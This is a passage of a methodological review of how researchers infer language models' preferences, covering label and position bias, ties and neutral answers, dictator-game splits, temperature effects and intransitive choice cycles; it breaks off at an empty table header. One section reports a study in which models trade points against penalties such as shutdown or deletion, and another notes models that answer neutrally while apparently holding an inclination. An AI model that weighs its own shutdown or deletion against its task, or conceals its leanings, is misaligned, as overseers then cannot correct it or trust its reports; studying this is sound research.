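Averaging over both orders removes most of the effect of the letter, whatever caused it. Without averaging, a model that answers "A" to every close pair seems to prefer whichever outcome came first. No utility scale can predict that, so the fit is poor. Averaging turns these answers into near ties, which improves the fit whether the model was indifferent or label bias was hiding a preference of 0.5.

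A better test would compare two corrections. Averaging frequencies treats the "always A" pairs almost as ties, while averaging log-odds keeps any small preference that remains. If these remaining differences help predict how the model chooses between x and some third outcome, the model was not indifferent, because in real ties they would be noise.

A very good overall fit isn't enough to tell indifference from default answers either. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven recent models on four subjects, such as animals and government policy. The utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4 percent, and never less than 88.9 percent. Yet the paper is about a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. A scale can also be this accurate because it predicts the many easy pairs correctly, which doesn't show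 whether the choices in close pairs reflect indifference or a default answer.

A model could also acquire the habit in a simpler way, from a *reward model*, a second model that developers often use during training to score the first one's answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found position bias in strong reward models too, and argues that training can pass such biases on. A model that learned to favour "A" in this way would not be expressing anything by choosing it.

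### Smaller price steps

GPT-4o's switch happened somewhere between $1,000 and $3,000 at one end and between $3,000 and $10,000 at the other, so the exact switch points are quite uncertain. For example, a hypothetical model might value the car at exactly $3,500 and have a constant label bias of b = 4. The difference in value between a sum of money m and the car would be Δ = 8 · ln(m/3,500).

| Sum offered | Δ | Chooses the money as option A | Chooses the money as option B | Average |
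|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | −10.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $2,500 | −2.7 | 79% | 0% | 39% |
| $3,000 | −1.2 | 94% | 1% | 47% |
| $3,500 | 0 | 98% | 2% | 50% |
| $4,000 | 1.1 | 99% | 5% | 52% |
| $5,000 | 2.9 | 100% | 24% | 62% |
| $10,000 | 8.4 | 100% | 99% | 99% |

This model behaves much as GPT-4o did at all three of the original prices. It clearly prefers the car to $1,000, clearly prefers $10,000 to the car, and almost always answers "A" at $3,000. But it isn't indifferent at $3,000. "A" is its more likely answer in both orders at every price from about $2,100 to $5,800.

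Smaller steps could therefore rule out exact indifference. If GPT-4o prefers more money to less and answers "A" in both orders at $3,000 and again at $4,000, it can't value both sums exactly as much as the car. It might be indifferent across a wide range of sums (thick indifference), be unable to compare money with cars, or have a label bias.

The log-odds can help to separate a model's preference for the money from its bias towards the label "A". For each price, let L₁ be the log-odds of choosing the money when it is option A, and L₂ the log-odds when it is option B. Then (L₁ + L₂)/2 measures the preference and (L₁ − L₂)/2 measures the bias.

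| Explanation | Prices with "A" in both orders | Preference for the money | Pull towards "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant label bias | a range | rises steadily with the price | the same at every price |
| "A" as a placeholder for exact ties | one price at most | rises steadily through zero | only at the tie |
| "A" as a placeholder for thick indifference or incomparability | a range | near zero inside the range, then jumps | only inside the range |

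Building such steps takes some care when the outcomes aren't sums of money. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) turned outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list into ladders of seven versions, in which one relevant property becomes gradually stronger. It checked the 146 ladders by showing GPT-5.5 every pair of versions from each ladder in both orders, 6,132 questions in all, and asking whether the higher version was a clear improvement. Similar ladders could replace the car and the three sums.

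### The same option under both labels

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) is about investments, but its data are relevant to these explanations. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between two portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of risk), and to reply with one letter.

Before answering, a model computes a score, called a *logit*, for each possible token. At a temperature of 1, the difference between the logits of "A" and "B" is the log-odds of answering "A". Buchanan and Foster point out that this rule has the same mathematical form as a standard economic model of choice, in which a person picks the option with the highest utility plus random noise, so they treat the logits as utilities. They could record the logits directly for seven models with public weights. For most of their work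 with the five private models, they estimated the probabilities from repeated samples.

The mathematics guarantees that the two rules match, but not that a logit measures only how good an option is. To check this, the researchers offered 170 portfolios against exact copies of themselves. If logits measured only value, both letters should be equally likely. They scored each model from 1, for equal probabilities, to 0, when one letter gets all the probability:

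| Model | Score for identical portfolios |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.797 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.269 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.088 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.001 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 |

GPT-4o and several other models nearly always gave the same letter. Yet all twelve models favoured a portfolio whenever it had both a higher return and a lower risk than the other.

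To see when the letter decides the choice, Buchanan and Foster asked the seven open models about each pair of portfolios in both orders. The models chose the same position twice in none of the 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk, in 14 percent of those that traded return against risk, and in 42 percent of those where a model's fitted utilities were equal. Buchanan and Foster write in the main text that models show the bias only when portfolios are exactly the same, but the 14 percent contradicts this.

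The placeholder reading and constant label bias both predict that order effects will be concentrated in close pairs. A constant bias of size b changes the choice only when the options differ in value by less than b. After correcting for position, the average difference in log-odds was 6.1 for the easy pairs, 4.2 for the trade-offs and 1.8 for the supposed ties.

That last figure also means that many of the supposed ties were not ties. In 58 percent of them, the model chose the same portfolio in both orders, so it favoured one even though the two were equal under the fitted formula.

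The identical portfolios give the placeholder reading more support. Qwen 3 (14B)'s score of 0.001 on them corresponds to a pull of roughly 7.6 in log-odds, while its average pull was 1.4 on the ordinary pairs used to estimate risk attitudes. Ministral's pull was about 3.1 on identical portfolios and 0.4 on ordinary ones. Part of the difference may be because pulls in opposite directions cancel in an average. Even so, a single constant b doesn't describe these models well, because they seem to default to one letter more strongly when the two options are visibly the same.

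It is less clear whether they do this for ties that aren't visible, such as $3,000 against a car. The scores also depend on wording and layout. Putting the same portfolios in a compact table raised Ministral's score from 0.088 to 0.725, while a more neutral wording lowered Gemma 2's from 0.797 to 0.173. A learned sign for "these are equal" shouldn't depend so much on how the question is presented.

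When the researchers asked four models for an explanation first, the average bias grew in all four and changed direction in one. Further training helped. When they trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to follow a chosen attitude to risk and penalised it for favouring a letter between identical portfolios, its score rose from 0.836 to about 0.99. So a model can learn to express a tie by giving the options equal probabilities, without needing a placeholder.

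Buchanan and Foster correct for position by averaging log-odds as described above. This works only if the bias is the same in both orders of a pair, though it can differ between pairs, as it did in their data. If the bias is 4 in one order and 3 in the other, a true preference of 0.5 is estimated as 1.

### Items that the order decides

Order can also matter a great deal in realistic choices. Laurito and colleagues asked five models to choose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a language model. They showed each pair in both orders. The models tended to choose the description written by a model, a tendency the researchers called "AI–AI bias".

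Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed these data in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. For 27 runs, the records show how often the model chose the text listed first. Each item falls into one of four patterns: the model chose the machine's text twice, the person's text twice, the first text twice or the second text twice. In the last two patterns, the order decided the choice. Such items made up between 8 and 84 percent of a run, with a median of 40 percent. The favoured position also varied between runs, with the model choosing the first text 92 percent of the time in one run and 11 percent in another.

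These items pull the averages towards one half. If the order decides a share d of the items, and the machine's text wins a share c of the others, its overall share is

(1 − d) × c + d/2

The order decided 72 percent of the items when Llama 3.1 (70B) judged product descriptions it had written, and 26 percent on average when the other four models judged the same descriptions. Llama chose its own descriptions 63 percent of the time, about 20 points less often than the other models chose them. Nearly the whole gap came from the order rather than from a lower preference for its own writing, since the formula puts c at about 96 percent for Llama and 94 percent for the other models. Żatuchin likewise found a difference of only 2 points among items where a model chose the same text in both orders.

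The median of 40 percent may reflect chance as well as label bias, because these runs asked about each item only once per order, and a model that chooses at random will sometimes pick the same position twice. If a model has no label bias and chooses the machine's text with probability p each time, it will pick the same position twice with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 40 percent when p is 0.72. "First twice" and "second twice" should then be equally common. But in 18 of the 27 runs, the model chose the machine's text significantly more or less often when it came first, so chance alone can't explain the results.

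The five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin declares a business interest because he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the counts are public, so others can check them.

Some studies report only how often a model picks the first option overall. *PerSo* (2026), which tests how well models understand persuasion, randomised the order of two persuaders and found that 12 of 15 models chose the first between 45 and 58 percent of the time. The other three leaned towards the second. A figure near 50 percent suggests that a model has no general lean towards either position, but it would also result if the model always chose the first option on half of the items and the second on the rest, regardless of their order. Detecting this requires asking about the same item in both orders.

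### What an order swap cannot separate

When researchers exchange two options, they usually change both the letter and the position of each one. So "A" in both orders could mean a liking for the letter or for whatever comes first. Four versions of the question can separate the two, with x first or second and labelled "A" or "B". If λ is the pull of the letter "A" and π the pull of the first position, the log-odds of choosing x are:

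| | x labelled "A" | x labelled "B" |
|---|---|---|
| x first | Δ + λ + π | Δ − λ + π |
| x second | Δ + λ − π | Δ − λ − π |

The average of all four is Δ. Researchers can also give the options random names, as *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) does before fitting mixtures of rankings. Buchanan and Foster tried random tokens as labels and saw no meaningful difference, which suggests their models respond to an option's position more than to its letter.

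Swapping the options can show that their order decides a model's answer, but not why. The model may be indifferent, may be unable to compare the options, may lack the information to do so, or may have a weak preference that the bias hides. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the answer "A" appeared when criteria favored different responses, not when the responses were equal. Six models judged pairs of responses on five yes-or-no criteria, with the results already filled in. The instructions told them to answer "EQUAL" if the responses matched on every criterion and "UNDERDETERMINED" if each was better on at least one.

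All six models labelled every matching pair "EQUAL" in both orders, but they sometimes named a winner on the conflicting pairs. When each response won the same number of criteria, two models never named a winner, and the other four occasionally did, always choosing the response shown as A. These models were applying a rule and had a separate answer for equality, so the result may not carry over to a forced choice about cars and money. But it shows that a model can fall back on "A" when considerations conflict, even if it recognises equality.

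Passing an order swap doesn't prove that a model weighed the options either. Pan and colleagues counted 577 cases in which a model named the same winner of a conflicting pair in both orders. In all of them, the model chose the response that won more criteria, although the instructions banned deciding by majority. The order had no influence on these answers, but a habit of counting criteria may have produced them.

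Models' preference for machine-written text raises the same difficulty. According to Żatuchin, all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over a person's 77 to 95 percent of the time, while human judges did so 36 percent of the time. Changing the order of the descriptions can't show whether the models chose GPT-4's because the product sounded better or because the style was familiar. To find out, researchers would have to keep the style and make the product worse.

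## Ties, neutral answers and even splits from language models

A language model that must answer "A" or "B" can't report a tie, so researchers have to infer one from its choices. If researchers offer a neutral answer or have the model divide money, it can give an even answer directly. They then need to check whether that answer depends on the options being compared.

### "Equal" and "it depends"

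*Mind the Gap* compared how models rank values in the abstract with how they choose in concrete cases. The abstract questions covered every pair of 16 values, such as privacy, truthfulness and creativity, in both orders and five wordings. A model could name one of the two values, answer that they deserve equal weight, or say that it depends. Across the 24 models, the share of questions that received one of the two neutral answers ranged from 48.2 to 100 percent.

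The concrete cases were 3,000 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. If a model chose to report a lie, for instance, that counted as a win for truthfulness and a loss for the values behind the other action. The researchers used these wins and losses to rank the 16 values a second time, then measured how well this ranking correlated with the abstract one.

| Neutral answers allowed | Correlation between the two rankings |
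|---|---|
| In neither task | varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 (405B) |
| In the abstract questions only | higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 (405B) |
| In both tasks | near zero or negative for many models |

The researchers left neutral answers out of both rankings, so in the second condition the abstract ranking came only from questions on which the model named a value. If models gave neutral answers to random pairs, leaving those answers out would only reduce the amount of data, and the correlation should fall slightly. The correlation rose, so the neutral answers were not random. Models seem to give them on pairs where a forced answer poorly predicts what the model does in a dilemma.

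Part of the rise may come from the wording of the abstract questions, which the researchers also made more uniform than in the earlier protocol they used as a baseline. A cleaner check would take one set of forced answers, delete the pairs that the same model calls neutral when neutral is an option, and compare the result with deleting the same number of pairs at random.

If a model answers every question neutrally, its answers give no information about any particular pair of values. When a model answers neutrally only some of the time, the type of neutral answer is still hard to interpret. Qwen 3 (8B) mostly chose "depends", while Gemma 3 (4B) chose "equal" in about 70 percent of cases. This difference could reflect how each model compares the values, or only which answer it gives by default. "Equal" was always option C and "depends" always option D, so a bias towards one letter could also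 contribute. Swapping the two values would not reveal such a bias, but shuffling all four answers would, as would a few questions with an obvious answer, such as kindness against cruelty.

### Why the correlation collapsed

Some models also answered neutrally in nearly all the dilemmas. A model that is neutral in 98 percent of 3,000 dilemmas makes only 60 choices from which to rank 16 values, so the resulting order is mostly noise. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of 16 items is typically between about -0.26 and 0.26. With so little data, correlations near or below zero are therefore to be expected even if the model's priorities have not changed. The model may also choose only when one action is plainly better, and such choices are weak evidence of its priorities.

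So the collapse doesn't show that the neutral answers in the dilemmas were meaningless. But the second condition suggests that they hid an inclination. When models had to choose an action, their choices matched their abstract rankings fairly well, which random picks would not have done. If this also holds for the models that answered "depends" to almost every dilemma, they had an inclination they could have used to choose and did not report it. That would be evidence of caution or habit rather than indifference.

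Leaving out neutral answers can also distort a ranking. Suppose a model rates privacy above two of the other 15 values and equal to the remaining 13, while it rates truthfulness above 12 values and below three. Privacy ranks higher because it wins 100 percent of its decided comparisons and truthfulness wins 80 percent. If each neutral answer counts as half a win, privacy drops to 57 percent and truthfulness stays at 80. Counting half a win suits "equal" better than "depends", because it treats the two values as tied.

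### Neutral answers that decide something

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked nine models which of two patients should receive a kidney, given facts such as the patients' ages, drinking habits and number of dependants. When the researchers added an option such as flipping a coin, the models rarely chose it, and much less often than people did.

The two studies' results may differ because their neutral answers did. "It depends" is a reasonable answer to a question about privacy and security, and it doesn't commit the model to anything. A coin flip decides who gets the kidney, and someone who can't rank two patients may still think it wrong to leave a life to chance. The studies also used different models and questions, so researchers could test this explanation by offering both kinds of neutral answer for the same dilemmas.

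Dickerson and colleagues also repeated 14 forced choices 60 times per model. The models went against their own most common answer in 0.2 to 6.2 percent of cases. Among people, 17.3 percent of answers went against the most common one, but that figure comes from many people who answered once each, so the comparison doesn't show that the models were more certain than any one person.

Training on a small number of human decisions made the models express indecision more often, though it did not fully reproduce the human pattern. A low rate of neutral answers in a released model may therefore reflect how its developers trained it more than how it compares the patients.

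### Ties between separate scores

Nobody knows how a model truly ranks privacy and security, but ties are easier to assess when there is an independent measure of which option is better. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared models' verdicts on other models' answers with reference scores for the quality of each answer.

GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of answers to the same prompt in two ways. When it scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, the two scores were equal in 59.8 percent of pairs. When it compared the two answers directly and could reply "A", "B" or "TIE", it declared a tie in only 3.9 percent. Separate scoring produces ties partly because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, much as people round their estimates to multiples of five or ten. Two answers can both receive 85 even if GPT-5 would choose one of them in a direct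 comparison.

In 3,662 of the pairs with equal scores, the reference scores differed. The direct comparison named a winner in 97.9 percent of these pairs, and its accuracy was 78.5 percent. For small differences in quality, accuracy was 66.3 percent, and for large ones 94.1 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. If the judge either recognises the better answer or guesses, its accuracy is

k + (1 − k)/2

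where k is the share of pairs in which it recognises the better answer. An accuracy of 78.5 percent gives k = 0.57. In more than half of these pairs, then, the tie came from the scoring format, because the judge could detect a difference when the format let it compare. For small differences k is only about 0.33, so many of those ties may reflect a real inability to tell the answers apart.

Direct comparison has the opposite fault. About 4,186 pairs had equal separate scores, and about 524 of these also had equal reference scores. Direct comparison produced about 273 ties in total. About 77 of them were among the 3,662 pairs whose separate scores were equal but whose reference scores differed, so at most 196 were among the 524. The judge therefore named a winner in at least 63 percent of the pairs where neither the separate scores nor the reference showed a difference.

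Some of those verdicts may be right, since the reference scores are only approximate measures of quality. But a judge that almost never declares a tie will also pick winners between equally good answers. Showing it the same answer twice, as Nielsen and Rigotti did with gambles, would show how often this happens.

The choice of format matters to developers who generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score, because a tie for the top score means picking at random. With two answers to choose from, scoring them separately captured 21 percent of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones, while comparing them directly captured 61 percent. About 500 very easy pairs inflate both figures. In a stricter test with four answers and a limited budget, direct comparison did worse than separate scoring.

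### Preferences with known gaps

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave models written preferences and asked questions about them, only some of which could be answered from those preferences. The researchers could therefore check whether a model recognised when a question had no determinate answer, which is impossible when the preferences are the model's own.

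For example, suppose a person prefers apples to bread, bread to cheese and cheese to dates. Her ranking doesn't determine whether she would rather have apples and dates or bread and cheese. She likes apples more than either item in the other bundle and dates less than either, so the answer depends on how much more she likes apples. On questions of this kind, all four models almost always chose the bundle with the top-ranked item, even when that bundle contained one item and the other contained 20. Only a few of their responses described this rule as an assumption.

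The habit was also stable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, each answered 60 such questions at temperatures of 0 and 1, and neither ever replied that the preferences didn't determine an answer. A researcher who repeated these questions would see what looks like a firm preference, although the ranking doesn't imply one. Letting models write and run code didn't help, because they built the same rule into their programs.

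Models did better when something was visibly missing. In one task, the researchers cut off the end of a ranking and asked about items that were no longer on it. The questions ended with "if known", as a hint. With 50 items in the original ranking, the share of correct responses was:

| Model | Compare two items, both missing | Rank four items, two missing |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-120B | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 0% |
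| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 43% | 0% |

In the second task, models usually ranked all four items, though the right response was to rank only the two on the list. The percentages in the first column shouldn't be taken as fixed traits, since GPT-5.2 was right every time with lists of 100 and 200 items.

Another task gave models preferences as a set of separate comparisons. If someone has said only that she prefers a to b and c to d, we can't infer which of a and d she prefers, because no chain of comparisons links them. Claude and Gemini often named a winner when no chain existed, for instance by counting how many other items each had beaten. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B often made the opposite error, stopping the search too early and calling two items incomparable when a chain did connect them.

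GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B therefore scored well on the questions without an answer partly for the wrong reason. A model that always replied "can't tell" would get all of those questions right. To judge whether the reply is informative, researchers have to compare how often a model gives it on questions without an answer and on questions with one.

Adding "there is not enough information to decide" as a multiple-choice option helped Gemini identify questions that lacked the necessary information, but led Claude to choose that option even when the answer was available. "Don't know" boxes in surveys raise the same problem.

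Stated ties caused errors too, even when the question had a definite answer. The researchers asked how many people in a group preferred one item to another. At a size of 50, the share of correct counts was lower when the rankings included ties, falling from 100 to 80 percent for GPT-5.2, from 90 to 70 percent for Gemini and from 70 to 30 percent for Claude. OSS-120B never counted correctly, with or without ties. Some of these mistakes may be slips in counting, but the drop suggests that models sometimes misread ties.

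The models in Pan and colleagues' study handled ties much better, but their instructions stated exactly when to answer "EQUAL" or "UNDERDETERMINED", while the models here had to work that out. The preferences also belonged to someone else, so the results don't show what happens when a model has no settled preference of its own. Even so, they make it risky to treat a model's confident answer as proof that it has a settled preference.

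### Splitting money with a stranger

In the *dictator game*, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to another, who has no say. The first player would earn the most by keeping everything, but people give away about 28 percent on average.

Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, had eight models play this game. They wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions and ran each ten times, which gave up to 100 answers per model in each set-up. The standard sum was $10. They then varied the amount, the unit (various currencies, litres of water, kilograms of rice) and the *system prompt*, the background instructions a developer gives a model before the user's message.

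For most models, the typical answer was half in every set-up. Models that departed from half usually gave more, and Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the sum. Qwen kept more than the others. Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference, while the long ones used for the chatbots DeepSeek and Grok made several models more generous. Einwiller and colleagues list Llama both among the models that changed and among those that hardly did, so its result is unclear.

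DeepSeek and Claude stayed close to an even split almost throughout. Gemini varied much more. It became more generous as the sum grew, whereas people become less generous, and it gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". Both names refer to the same currency, so no view about fairness can explain the difference.

A model's usual split may also depend on the answer format. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran dictator games and several related games with four models. Replacing open answers with multiple choice significantly changed the results of all four in about half of the games.

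### A norm or a default

An even split can follow a norm of fairness, and for people it often does. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, describe the equal split as the social norm in dictator games. They use a simple formula for the pull of such a norm. If a person's contribution c falls short of the norm c*, her utility is

u = x − γ(c − c*)²

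where x is the money she keeps and γ measures how much she cares about following the norm. The norm itself depends on the situation. If the first player had to work for the money, for instance, people may consider the recipient less deserving.

A default answer doesn't depend on the facts that matter to fairness. To tell it apart from a fairness norm in a model, researchers can change those facts, such as how much the recipient needs the money, who earned it, and what giving costs. They should also change facts that don't matter, such as the colour of the recipient's shirt. A split that changes with need and merit but not with shirt colour probably reflects a norm. One that never changes may be a default, and one that changes when "BTC" is replaced with "Bitcoin" depends on wording.

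Einwiller and colleagues did not vary need, merit or the cost of giving, so the consistent even splits they observed fit both explanations. Their games also had only one recipient. Adding a second recipient, as in the regrouping test, would show whether a model that gives half to one recipient gives a third to each of two.

Cost is the easiest of the three to quantify. Suppose the model has 100 units and the recipient gets m units for each one the model gives up. Both players end up with the same amount if the model gives up 100/(1 + m) units.

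| Rule | m = 0.25 | m = 1 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the units by default | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Give up half on principle | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Leave both players with the same amount | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Produce the highest total | 0 | any | 100 |

The standard game has m = 1, where all four rules allow a half split. Testing other values of m separates a norm of equal outcomes from a default, but a firm principle of giving up half still looks like a default. Varying need or merit could help tell those two apart, unless the principle ignores need and merit as well.

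Wang and colleagues did vary the exchange rates in a separate task, over 25 rounds in which a model divided 100 points between itself and another player. They tested whether the choices were consistent with maximising some utility function. On a scale where 1 means perfectly consistent, the four models scored between 0.968 and 0.999 on average, compared with 0.860 to 0.967 in studies of people. Random choices scored significantly lower.

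However, high consistency doesn't rule out a default. If each point is worth a to the model and b to the other player, keeping s points produces payoffs of a × s and b × (100 − s). The product of these payoffs is largest at s = 50, whatever a and b are. A model that always split the points evenly would therefore score 1 as a perfect maximiser of that product, even if it ignored the exchange rates. Readers need to consider the scores together with how much the split changed.

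### Looking inside the model

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for the source of the split inside one small model, Llama 3.1 (8B). The model gave away an average of 46.4 percent with neutral instructions, 49.1 percent when told to act as a generous person, and 22.1 percent when told to act as a selfish one.

So the model could depart from half, but these instructions more or less tell it what to do, and it can follow them without any view about fairness. The small effect of "generous" is more interesting, since a generous person might well give more than half. The model may treat half as the generous amount, or half may just as well be its default answer unless the prompt asks for selfishness.

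Zhang and colleagues then looked for *features*, patterns in the model's internal activity that often correspond to recognisable ideas, and picked out those that differed between the generous and selfish instructions. They sorted some of these by whether they were more active during quick associative tasks or tasks that need several steps of reasoning. Features linked to words such as "split" and "equal" were mostly more active during the reasoning tasks.

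The researchers then changed the features directly. They kept the generous instructions but replaced the activity of the reasoning features with the activity recorded under the selfish instructions, and the model gave 10.3 percentage points less. Doing the same to the quick-association features reduced giving by only 1.0 point. In a separate test, pushing the model's activity in the generous or selfish direction hardly changed its numerical answers to three logic puzzles, so the effect was not a general shift in the numbers it produced.

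Zhang and colleagues suggest that fairness in this model may be more closely tied to deliberation than to automatic responses. This is some evidence that "50" is not just a default answer. But the feature labels only describe the tasks on which a feature is active, and a default answer must also have some internal cause. The researchers included dictator games with multipliers of 0.25 and 4 to check that their intervention still worked, and pushing the model towards generosity raised giving there too. A test for a default would instead compare the model's splits at the two multipliers without the intervention.

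### Raising a penalty step by step

Changing one fact in several steps gives more detail than changing it once. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) did this in *Beyond Mimicry*, using penalties instead of even splits. They asked eight models to pick 1, 2 or 3 and earn that many points. Picking 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or less computing power, with a strength from 0 to 10. In one version, picking 2 earned the model free time instead of picking 3 bringing a penalty. The researchers collected 50 answers at each strength.

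The choice of 3 changed significantly with the strength of the consequence in 23 of the 48 combinations of eight models and six consequences. The researchers classed five combinations as coherent trade-offs, 17 as weak ones and 26 as no trade-off. Gemini 2.5 Pro gradually stopped picking 3 as restrictions on its capabilities grew. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked 3 until the threat of deletion reached strength 5. Claude Opus 4.1 stopped as soon as there was any threat of deletion, but most other penalties did not affect its choices.

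The count of five is probably too low. A model's choices were classed as coherent only if their frequency moved in the same direction at every step, and with 50 answers per step, chance often produces a small reversal. If a model's true frequency of picking 3 fell evenly from 90 percent at strength 0 to 10 percent at strength 10, at least four out of five experiments would still show one or more steps in the wrong direction. Some of the combinations classed as weak may therefore be smooth trade-offs.

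Strength 0 is a useful control because picking 3 then carries no penalty. In the curves that Mikaelson and colleagues fitted, GPT-3.5 Turbo picks 3 only about 1 percent of the time at strength 0 in the shutdown version, and hardly more often at strength 10. It gave up a point almost every time even at strength 0, which looks like a default or a reaction to the word "shutdown". GPT-4o's choices did change significantly with the strength of the shutdown threat, but its fitted curve also has it picking 3 only about 10 percent of the time at strength 0. A model can therefore respond significantly to strength and still respond much more to the mere mention of a penalty.

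A model that picks 3 at every strength is harder to interpret. It may not care about deletion, it may not have taken in the penalty, or it may just be following the prompt, which told models that their goal was to choose the number that maximised their points. A prompt that left out this goal and stated only what each number brings would remove the third explanation.

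## Repeated samples and reasoning length in language models

People who are asked the same question repeatedly may copy their earlier answers or deliberately alternate between options. A language model can't do either when each repetition is in a new conversation, and researchers can collect thousands of its answers. But those answers depend on the temperature setting, which has no counterpart in people.

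### How temperature hides near ties

When a model answers with a single letter, the software divides the difference between the two logits by the temperature T before it draws the letter. If the logit of "A" is g higher than that of "B", the chance of "A" is

P(A) = σ(g/T)

where σ is again the logistic function.

Suppose g is 0.2. At a temperature of 1, the model answers "A" 55 percent of the time, which is close to a tie. At a temperature of 0, it answers "A" every time, just as it would if g were 4.

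| Log-odds gap g | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 60% | 55% | 52% |
| 1 | 100% | 88% | 73% | 62% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 88% |

A choice frequency therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the temperature. In the table, a frequency of 88 percent can come from a gap of 1 or a gap of 4. Multiplying the log-odds of the observed frequency by the temperature gives the gap. For example, a frequency of 60 percent has log-odds of 0.4, so at a temperature of 0.5 the gap is 0.2.

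At a temperature of 0, repeating a question gives no new information, but changing the options still does. If a model picks a car over $3,400 and $3,600 over the car, whichever option comes first, its point of indifference lies between the two sums. The researcher can't tell how quickly the preference grows on either side of that point, so the model may prefer $5,000 to the car slightly or overwhelmingly.

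The formula also works only if the letter is the first thing the model writes. If the model reasons first, the temperature affects every token of the reasoning, and a different word early on can lead to a different conclusion, so multiplying by T no longer recovers the gap. At a temperature of 0, the researcher sees a single line of reasoning, even if another with the opposite conclusion was almost as probable.

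### What more samples leave open

With 10,000 samples, a researcher can measure a choice frequency of 55 percent to within about one percentage point. She can then be confident that the model chooses x slightly more often than y, but she can't tell why. The model may have a slight preference for x, with a value difference of 0.2. It may answer at random 80 percent of the time and otherwise choose x three times out of four, since 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55. Or it may firmly favour x in 55 percent of the samples and y in the rest. Another million samples would not distinguish these cases, because the model chooses x 55 percent of the time in all three.

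Samples from one prompt also measure only how the model answers that prompt. If rewording the question changes an answer's frequency by ten percentage points, 100 samples from each of ten wordings give a better estimate of the model's general tendency than 1,000 samples from one wording.

### Cycles that a single ranking can't produce

Asking a model to compare many pairs can reveal more than repeating one comparison. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young asked seven models with public weights to compare every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks. The models chose which joke was funnier, which American city had more people, which isotope had the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. The last task came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment on dilemmas for self-driving cars. The researchers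 presented each pair in both orders and four wordings, and sampled each version several times at the model's default temperature.

Researchers usually treat inconsistent answers as noise around one ranking. If they are right, and the noise is equally strong for every item, the choice frequencies should obey a rule called *strong stochastic transitivity*. If x beats y and y beats z at least half the time each, x should beat z at least as often as the larger of those two frequencies. For example, if x beats y 70 percent of the time and y beats z 80 percent of the time, x should beat z at least 80 percent of the time, because x and z differ in value by at least as much as either of the other pairs.

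Sampling alone will produce some violations, so Chawla and colleagues worked out how many to expect. They scored each item by its average share of wins, fitted a rising curve that turns differences in score into choice frequencies, and used it to simulate 1,000 data sets. For nearly every combination of model and task, the real violations were larger than the simulated ones. In one violation, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

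The excess also appeared when the researchers analyzed each wording and order separately, so mixing prompts can't explain it. Its size varied widely. In the typical wording and order, the average shortfall from the rule exceeded the simulated one by 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine, but by only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. With this many samples, even a trivial departure from a single ranking is statistically significant.

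One weakness of the test is that choices can break the rule without forming a cycle and still fit Mazeika and colleagues' utility formula, because the formula gives each outcome its own variance. A violation alone therefore doesn't refute the formula, but a cycle like the one with the athlete does, because under the formula, the outcome with the higher average utility always wins more than half the time.

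The other problem is that the paper's procedure, as printed, draws two random letters to label each pair of items and keeps them for all of that pair's samples. If a model tends to choose some letters over others, each pair's results will have their own bias in both orders, which no ranking of the items could predict. Drawing new letters for every sample would remove this explanation. Buchanan and Foster saw little effect of random labels in their models, so the bias may be small.

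### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's answers come from a mixture of rankings, each of them consistent. In their formula, every sample first picks ranking k with probability π_k, and that ranking then determines the answer, apart from a random-answer share α_k of its own:

P(x over y) = Σ π_k · [ α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) · σ(θ_k(x) − θ_k(y)) ]

Here θ_k(x) is the value of x in ranking k. They included the random-answer share because in hard ethical cases a model's output is often a refusal to choose or a statement that the choice is random.

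They summarise how many rankings a model needs with an *effective number*, exp(−Σ π_k ln π_k). Two equally weighted rankings give 2, while weights of 90 and 10 percent give 1.4 because the second ranking contributes little. The fit allowed at most five rankings.

| | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
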